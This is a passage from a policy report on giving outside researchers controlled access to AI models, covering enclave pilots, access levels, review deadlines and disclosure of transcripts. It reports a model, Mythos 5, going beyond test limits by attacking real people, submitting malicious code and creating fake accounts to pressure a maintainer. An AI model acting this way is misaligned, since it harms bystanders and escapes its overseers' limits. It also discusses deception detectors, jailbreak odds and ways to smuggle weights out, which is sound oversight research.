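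Existing software for such requests has left the decision to the owner. OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes PySyft, a free tool that lets researchers propose a program and lets the owner of the data or model approve and run it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial at the French video platform Dailymotion. Researchers wrote their program on mock data, and the company then ran it on records of its algorithm's recommendations. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. In all of OpenMined's deployments up to that point, the owner could refuse any question. Beers and Toner also mention a proposed American law under which the National Science Foundation would vet research projects and social media companies would have to supply the information.

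Someone also has to vet each person who will log in, since the UK Biobank breach reportedly involved two people who had never applied. The checks would cover the researcher's identity, employer and links to rival developers. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends assessing the evaluators' own computer security before granting access and using accounts that expire automatically.

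One accreditation could cover every developer, much as the UK Statistics Authority's covers many government departments, so that researchers don't have to be accredited again by each company. Sanctions could follow the Census Bureau's scale, from a warning letter to a lifetime ban, though breaking the rules usually wouldn't be a crime.

### Settings and data

In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors, made worse by inadequate protection. Like UK Biobank, Meta had let approved researchers take copies. In each setting below, the developer keeps control of the weights.

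| Setting | What researchers can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Send any request that the developer's software supports | The developer decides which tests are possible |
| Remote desktop | View internals on screen and write their own programs | Someone can photograph the screen or lend a login |
| Submitted code | Send in a program and receive its results | Researchers can't look at the data behind an odd result |
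| Room at the developer | Read documents, question staff and use internal tools | Travel, expense and limited time |

An interface is the easiest setting to offer widely, but developers can use it to limit what outsiders study. According to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, an OpenMined case study published on the British government's website, a company can build an interface for the audits it finds acceptable and then refuse others because of the cost of adding them.

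Submitted code can run on the developer's ordinary servers or in a secure enclave, which is hardware that hides code and data from the machine's owner and proves which software ran. Researchers need the enclave if they want to keep their questions secret from the developer, or if they don't trust the developer to run the agreed program.

A statistical office can replace an exact age with a ten-year band, but a developer can't blur a model's weights without changing how the model behaves. For a model, "safe data" is therefore mostly a choice of what to show:

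- Internals: the researchers may see word probabilities, activations or the weights themselves, and may or may not be able to change them.
- Version: they may get the released model, a snapshot from partway through training, or a version that never learned to refuse harmful requests.
- Safeguards: the developer may leave its safety filters on, switch them off, or show how the filters scored each message.

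The last two choices affect what a test can prove. If a model with its filters on doesn't explain how to make a toxin, the researchers can't tell whether the model lacks the information or a filter blocked the answer. The developer should keep the model version unchanged throughout the study and publish a hash of it. Otherwise the researchers, like the Huawei inspectors, might be unable to show that they had examined the version in use.

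Hurel and colleagues consider the riskiest kind of access to be permission to change a model's internals, because an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. The developer can protect its customers by giving researchers a separate copy to retrain and deleting it afterwards. But a copy without safeguards would be dangerous if someone stole it, so this work needs one of the stricter settings.

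### Outputs

A research paper about a model could reveal trade secrets or help someone cause harm, and these two risks need different reviewers. For trade secrets, the European Medicines Agency's procedure would work reasonably well. The developer would mark specific passages and give a reason for each, and the panel would decide. For dangerous content, the panel would need specialists who don't work for the developer, such as experts in biological weapons. They could often delay publishing a passage instead of deleting it, because a method for defeating a safeguard does less harm once the developer has repaired the safeguard.

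The scheme also needs deadlines. Developers could have 30 days to propose redactions, after which the researchers could publish. For an unrepaired flaw, the panel could extend this to 90 days, Project Zero's current limit. Tables of scores in an agreed format could be released the same day. Developers could not remove a conclusion. The panel would publish how many redactions it had allowed and why, much as Vivli publishes refusals.

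The only deadline Hurel and colleagues propose is for researchers, who would have to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a set number of hours. That rule is sensible, but their list of controls sets no deadline for the developer to clear a publication.

### What the enclave pilots tested

An enclave's protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The chip encrypts everything in its working memory with a temporary key, so the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it. The system also computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the list of hashes with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. In a check called attestation, each party compares these hashes with those of the software it agreed to, and sends in its model or its questions only if they match. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues,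 2026) acknowledges that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer could still cheat if they worked together.

OpenMined tried the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for one of Anthropic's own, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's secret test. Each side provided a mock version of its material, which a researcher could use to write the evaluation program. Both sides then approved the program, and the enclave ran it, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

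With everyone on one call, it took 28 minutes to agree on the program and run it. The transfer and the run took just over one minute of that. Beers and Toner report that the run took "under two hours", which is hard to reconcile with the shorter figure, though both are brief.

The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a program and hold each other to it. But both the model and the questions were public, so neither side had a real secret to protect, as OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code. Five questions to a tiny model also give little idea of how the method would perform at full size. The team had planned to measure how long each organisation took to get internal approval, which may be the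 slowest step, but its account gives no figure.

In 2026 Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model whose weights are confidential, into an enclave for two evaluators to test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the tests on 27 August. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used reserve prompts that no model had ever processed. They came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

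The weights and prompts went encrypted to an enclave in Google's cloud. Google couldn't see the prompts or answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that only AVERI decrypted and graded its run.

The design also lets each side hide parts of its code if software can confirm that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Gemini depends on Google's own unpublished components, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so this check couldn't cover all the code. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The usual argument for enclaves relies on the cloud company having little reason to cheat, but here the cloud company was also the developer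 being tested.

Trask and colleagues don't report how Gemini scored, so their paper is evidence about the method but not about the model's safety. The evaluators had black-box access, meaning they sent prompts and read answers, so the pilot did not test whether outsiders could safely work with a model's internals. AVERI's run used a single graphics chip, and the team lists larger models spread over many machines as future work. The team also reports that legal agreements and code review now delay such evaluations more than computing speed does.

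OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how OpenMined and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, used PySyft to examine a non-public dataset that EleutherAI hosted. OpenMined planned two servers with no network connection between them (an air gap), so someone would have to carry approved code across. The partners cared more about demonstrating the method than about any particular finding. Because EleutherAI was a willing host, the project provides little evidence about whether a commercial developer would open its training data, which may contain trade secrets and other people's copyrighted work.

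### A worked example: testing a detector of deception

Suppose a university team thinks it can detect when a model is deceiving its user. The model's words may give nothing away, but its activations might follow a different pattern when it produces a deliberate falsehood. The team writes 2,000 conversations, and in half of them it gives the model instructions or incentives to mislead. It then runs the model and records the activations at one layer, which is one stage of the computation. If that layer produces d numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), a simple detector gives the token a score:

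s = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c_d a_d + b

Here the a's are the activations. The team chooses the c's and b so that deceptive passages get high scores and honest ones get low scores, and then tests the detector on new conversations.

The team needs the activations but not the weights. If d is 10,000, each conversation has 500 tokens and each number takes two bytes, the activations from one layer take up 20 gigabytes. Nobody could check a file of that size by eye, so the activations should stay with the developer, but the team can take out a table showing how often the detector was right.

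The detector itself is harder to classify. It consists of only 10,001 numbers, but counting them reveals the layer's width, and Charnock and colleagues list such details among the trade secrets that access can expose. The developer could keep the detector and let other researchers use it through an interface.

| | Remote desktop | Submitted code |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Panel decides within 30 days | Same |
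| People | Full background check and training for everyone who logs in | Check of identity and employer; short course |
| Settings | Developer's servers, with no internet and no way to copy files out | Enclave; only the program reads the activations |
| Data | Activations from every layer of one fixed version; no weights | Same |
| Outputs | Staff check every file | Staff check the program; software limits the size and format of results |
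| Risk left | Photographs, shared logins, remembered design details | Data hidden in results; flaws in the enclave or in uninspected code |
| Research lost | Little, except that the detector stays behind | Researchers can't examine surprising cases |
| Delay before starting | Four to five months | Five to six weeks |
| Delay afterwards | About six weeks for each release of results | At least a week for each new program |

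The delays assume that the enclave already exists, that a decision takes the 30 days YODA and Vivli aim for, and that background checks and reviews take as long as they usually do at the Census Bureau. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations, so with these delays neither team would have results before a new model's release. An AI developer might work faster. Accrediting researchers in advance would remove most of the wait for the desktop, and the panel could also approve the study once for a series of models.

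Submitted code gives much better protection against the theft of a model. A dishonest programmer might try to smuggle data out in the results, but if the server limits each job to 2,000 two-byte scores, a job can carry at most 4 kilobytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so stealing it this way would take 250 million jobs, even if the program could read the weights. Small secrets are much harder to protect, since the width of a layer, for example, would fit in a single score.

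The remote desktop is better for the research than submitting code. Suppose the detector is right 95 percent of the time. On a desktop, the team can read the highest-scoring passages and may discover that the detector is responding to role-play, which was more common in the deceptive conversations. A team that submits code sees only the accuracy figure and may conclude that the detector recognizes deception. It could submit another program to test for role-play, but only if it thought of that possibility.

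The team can write its program on a public model first, much as economists write theirs on artificial tax records. But the public model will have different layers, so the team can't know in advance which layer of the confidential model to use, and its program will have to try them all.

Recording activations inside an enclave also slows the model down. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), whose company sells the enclave software, describe tests of it by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. With GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, the enclave made recording about a third slower. The paper's detailed timings, which appear to come from another model, show a larger slowdown that has little to do with the enclave. Recording turns off a shortcut that normally speeds up the chip, so the same work took 3.5 times as long outside the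 enclave and almost five times as long inside it. For 2,000 conversations, the added time is small compared with a wait of several weeks.

A sensible compromise would be to use both settings. The team could explore on a remote desktop with an older model, whose design is less valuable to competitors. It could then submit the finished program to run on the newest model, with fresh conversations that the developer has never seen.

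### Access levels and RUSI's matrix

Two frameworks from 2026 were designed for AI models from the start. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels and match them to the standards in the EU's code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, raw reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards | Basic facts about training; more detail on safeguards | At least 20 working days | Best practice |
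| AL2 | Also word probabilities, filter responses and retraining on the evaluator's data | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 working days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Also full activations and unrestricted methods of retraining | Also full internal test reports and the make-up of the training data | More than 20 working days | More innovative |

They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, and the Gemini pilot did not change that.

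The levels mostly specify the "data" control of the Five Safes. They add a minimum length of time, which the Five Safes lack and evaluators badly need. Charnock and colleagues discuss safeguards such as temporary accounts and audit trails, but the levels don't specify who approves a project or who clears the results. The access the deception team needs also falls between two levels. Charnock and colleagues count viewing some activations as grey-box access, but their detailed list for AL2 omits them. Hurel and colleagues, who borrow the levels, put selected activations in AL2. A developer and an evaluator could therefore sign an agreement for "AL2" and disagree about whether it includes the activations the team needs.

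RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix starts from the threats. Hurel and colleagues developed it with Google's support, through three workshops and individual consultations with a total of 39 experts. Its rows are types of access, such as querying the model or reading its internals, and its columns are risks, such as theft of the model or a stolen password. Hurel and colleagues rate a combination "high" if that type of access is a primary means of carrying out the attack, "medium" if it makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" if it contributes little.

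For reading a model's internals, they rate theft and accidental exposure high, and the bypassing of safeguards medium. But this row covers both activations and weights, and theft is rated high largely because someone could copy the weights, which the deception team would never receive. A developer that looked only at the rating might refuse a fairly safe request. The ratings also don't show how much risk would remain on a remote desktop or in an enclave, because the controls are in a separate table. That table assigns every control to the developer, alone or jointly with the evaluator, and gives no role to an independent body.

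The matrix is still useful as a checklist of what could go wrong. Someone filling in the five controls for a new project could easily forget old accounts that still work, or the risk that leaked test results would reveal a model's weaknesses to an attacker. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and want to revise them as evidence accumulates.

### The missing measure of risk

The main criticism of the Five Safes applies to this scheme too. In *Not fit for Purpose* (2020), Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and David Watts object that the framework gives no way to measure safety and no reason to prefer strong technical protection over weak promises. They also argue that it treats the risk of disclosure as fixed, although new data and new attacks can make an old arrangement unsafe. UK Biobank's use of a contract as its "safe setting" supports their criticism.

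Felix Ritchie and Elizabeth Green reply that the Five Safes can organise a decision but can't make it, and that a numerical score would be false precision. This is a fair answer for the arrangement as a whole, because nobody can put a credible number on the chance that a member of the deception team sells a photograph to a competitor. RUSI's "high" and "medium" ratings are also expert opinions.

But a developer should still measure what it can. It can calculate how many bytes a job may carry out, as in the example. It can hire people to attack the remote desktop and report how far they got, or plant forbidden material in some results and count how often the checkers catch it. It can time how long it takes to shut down a compromised account. None of these tests measures the total risk, but each would show whether a control works, and the developer could repeat them whenever the model, the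 software or the known attacks change. The panel could make approval depend on the results, so that a contract alone would no longer count as a safe setting.

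## Where the precedents do not fit AI models

Medicine, statistics and computer security developed their access rules for patients' records, tax returns and software, and AI models differ from these in six ways. Two of the differences only make the borrowed controls less effective: the developer is usually the subject of the research, and its models keep changing. Each of the other four stops a particular control from working. Criminal penalties and compulsory filing need a law behind them. A six-week review can't inform a release that is three weeks away. Minimum counts can't make a dangerous transcript safe, and a rule that researchers publish once a flaw is fixed doesn't work if the flaw is never fully fixed.

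### The developer is the subject of the research

An economist in a census laboratory usually studies wages or companies, so the Census Bureau loses little if the results are unwelcome, and its staff can check them with little conflict of interest. The exception is the occasional study of errors in the census itself. A safety researcher at an AI company studies the company's own product, and the company could lose customers over the findings.

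Drug companies are in the same position, and medicine already has a remedy. Yale decides on requests for data from Johnson & Johnson's trials, and the company has no input on the substance of the papers. An AI developer can host research on its own models if someone else approves the projects and decides on redactions.

It also helps if the evaluators hold their own evidence. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a test of its hacking skills. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs. AISI had run the tests itself, and it published a first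 report on 4 August. AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on the same day in October. Readers benefited from having both accounts, because AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on and had its own conduct to explain.

### Access that depends on goodwill

By statute, a census researcher who leaks a tax record can go to prison, and a drug company must file its trial reports to get a licence. Most access to unreleased AI models depends instead on a contract that the developer is free not to sign. Without a statute, breaking an oath of confidentiality is not a crime, and a researcher whom a developer turns away has no legal right to access.

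On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the two differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 went on general sale, while Mythos 5.1, which allows more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, went to approved partners. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give the UK's AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release. It was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. A year earlier, Anthropic had described giving government researchers access to systems at several stages of development, including non-public configurations.

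Anthropic does not seem to have stated why it left AISI out. It announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. A likely reason emerged later that month, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic declined to comment.

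A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That doesn't fully explain the decision, because AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations after a government review (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

By October the US had reversed its position and developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI had lost its early access and regained the chance of it in about six weeks, and it had no legal right to test the models at any point.

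The United States has no federal law that entitles outside researchers to examine a model before release. The administration's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, but this requirement doesn't give anyone else access to look for them. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and fine developers that refuse it access. Independent research teams can't use these powers themselves. The EU's code of practice covers outside evaluators but applies only to companies that have signed it.

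Without a new law, the best solution is probably a contract like Yale's, in which a developer agrees in advance to supply every new model to an outside body. The developer then couldn't make an exception for an awkward release. Such a contract wouldn't have helped AISI much if the real obstacle was the White House's request. A British or European law that made testing a condition of sale, as it is for medicines, would be stronger, but a regulator can't use a licence as leverage when the company isn't allowed to export the product. This happened in June, when the US government temporarily barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

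### Results about a model no longer in use

The records of a finished trial stay the same. The reanalysis of Study 329 could recount suicidal events more than a decade after the original paper because the patients' files hadn't changed. But an AI developer can retrain, replace or withdraw a model, and a published result may then describe a model nobody uses.

The size of the change can be large. Ticong reports a simulation in which Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 80 percent of runs with Mythos 5 and about 30 percent with Mythos 5.1. Anyone who applied the older figure to the newer model would have overstated the problem, while anyone who assumed that the update had solved it would have been badly wrong. (Anthropic cautioned that the test doesn't predict how the models behave in real use.)

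A model's name does not reliably identify what a researcher has tested. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's safeguards pass queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but safety researchers ask the kind of questions that trigger it, so they could end up evaluating the wrong model. The safeguards can also affect ordinary work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (Paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on a coding test in Anthropic's results, although their weights were identical.

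A model may also change while outside evaluators are testing it before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that after 20 working days, the version the evaluators received may differ too much from the one customers get.

Keeping the model version fixed for the length of a study solves part of this problem. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to models that developers have replaced, so that others can repeat the work. Storing old weights costs little, but running them takes up chips that the developer could use for newer models. Researchers could also write their tests as programs and rerun them on each new version, which would show whether a problem was shrinking.

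Findings about an old version often still matter. AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), came out more than seven weeks after Mythos 5.1. It reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, so the work is relevant to more than one retired version.

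New versions of an AI model make earlier results harder to apply and repeat. Huawei's inspectors faced a milder form of this problem with the company's base stations. Replication becomes impossible only if the developer deletes the old model or refuses to run it.

### Six-week reviews and three-week gaps

A six-week check of results like the Census Bureau's is tolerable for a paper on the gender pay gap, whose findings will still hold months later, but it is too slow to help someone decide whether a model is safe to release this month. New models can come out only weeks apart. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks later. On 22 September, it released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

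The research itself takes time, so cutting the paperwork wouldn't be enough. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses. They can run existing tests but rarely have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week.

Researchers can get accredited in advance and prepare their tests on the previous model. They can then report scores in an agreed format within days and publish the full paper later. A developer would learn whether a known problem had got worse, but the tests might well miss a new one.

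The other answer is to delay the release. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the regulator has finished assessing it, even if a rival's product is due soon. AI developers set their own release dates, and a developer that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule for all developers would remove much of that disadvantage, but it would also delay public access to useful models.

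### Transcripts that can do harm

Staff who check statistics look for people who might be recognisable in a table, and a figure generally becomes safer as more people contribute to it. Findings about AI often take the form of transcripts of what the model wrote and did. If a model gives a tester working instructions for making a toxin, the transcript may contain no personal information, so a check for small counts would not flag it. Requiring at least ten such transcripts would make the release more dangerous, because it would contain more instructions.

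The numerical rules therefore do not work here, and someone has to judge what each passage could help a reader do. Charnock and colleagues say that transcripts may reveal weaknesses in safeguards and details of particular pathogens, among other things. They suggest that developers remove hazardous details that aren't central to the result, or show the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security.

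Sometimes the hazardous detail is itself the result. If a model gives instructions for making a toxin, readers can't judge whether they would work without seeing them. Researchers could keep such details in a confidential annex, as California did with its voting-machine reports, and publish how often the model gave dangerous answers and how they graded those answers. A second team of specialists could read the full transcripts and state publicly whether it agreed. Other readers would have to trust the second team, but that is better than trusting only the developer.

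Many findings don't need controlled access. AISI's description of the fake accounts shows how serious Mythos 5's behaviour was without including the malicious code. But its transcripts involved a real software maintainer, so the older rules about protecting people's identities still apply.

### Weaknesses that come back

Security researchers wait for a patch because it removes the flaw from every machine that installs it. An AI developer can retrain a model or add a filter, but this often makes a weakness rarer without removing it. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

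1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a developer cuts the success rate of a jailbreak from 50 percent to 1 percent, an attacker who can try 100 times still has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The fall from 80 to 30 percent between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 was a much smaller improvement.

A fix can also leave the weakness somewhere else. Paddo reports that in Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model that the safeguards had passed the request to. If a developer has published a model's weights, no fix will reach the copies people have already downloaded.

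If researchers could publish only after a fix, a developer could postpone publication indefinitely by saying that the work wasn't finished. Fixed deadlines like CERT/CC's avoid this. After the deadline, researchers could disclose that a model has a weakness, which versions it affects and how often an attack works. The exact prompts would go through the same review as a dangerous transcript. The developer and the researchers could also agree at the start on how low the attack's success rate must be for the weakness to count as fixed.

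Ordinary deadlines still work for flaws in the software around a model, such as a bug that exposes customers' conversations, because the developer can patch these completely.

### The argument that secrecy always looks insuperable

People who favour wider access can point out that companies have made similar objections before. Drug companies argued that entire study reports were confidential, but the European Medicines Agency now publishes them. Microsoft and Huawei let governments read source code that they would never have shown a competitor. Charnock and colleagues expect that developers can mostly manage the risks with technical safeguards and practices from other industries, such as supervised reading rooms.

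This argument is persuasive for test reports, training records and most of a model's internals, but weaker for the weights. A rival that reads a study report still has to make the drug and win a licence for it, whereas a thief with a model's weights has the finished product. Source code carries a similar risk, since someone who copies all of it may be able to build the program, yet governments have managed to inspect it. Most research on models doesn't require handing over a copy of the weights, and the enclave pilots suggest that outsiders can run at least simple tests without one.

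The precedents are less encouraging about why companies agreed to give access. Drug companies needed a licence, and Huawei wanted to keep selling to British telephone networks. Roche had no such immediate reason to release its Tamiflu reports, and it resisted for about four years. An AI developer that resisted for that long would probably have replaced the model in question several times.
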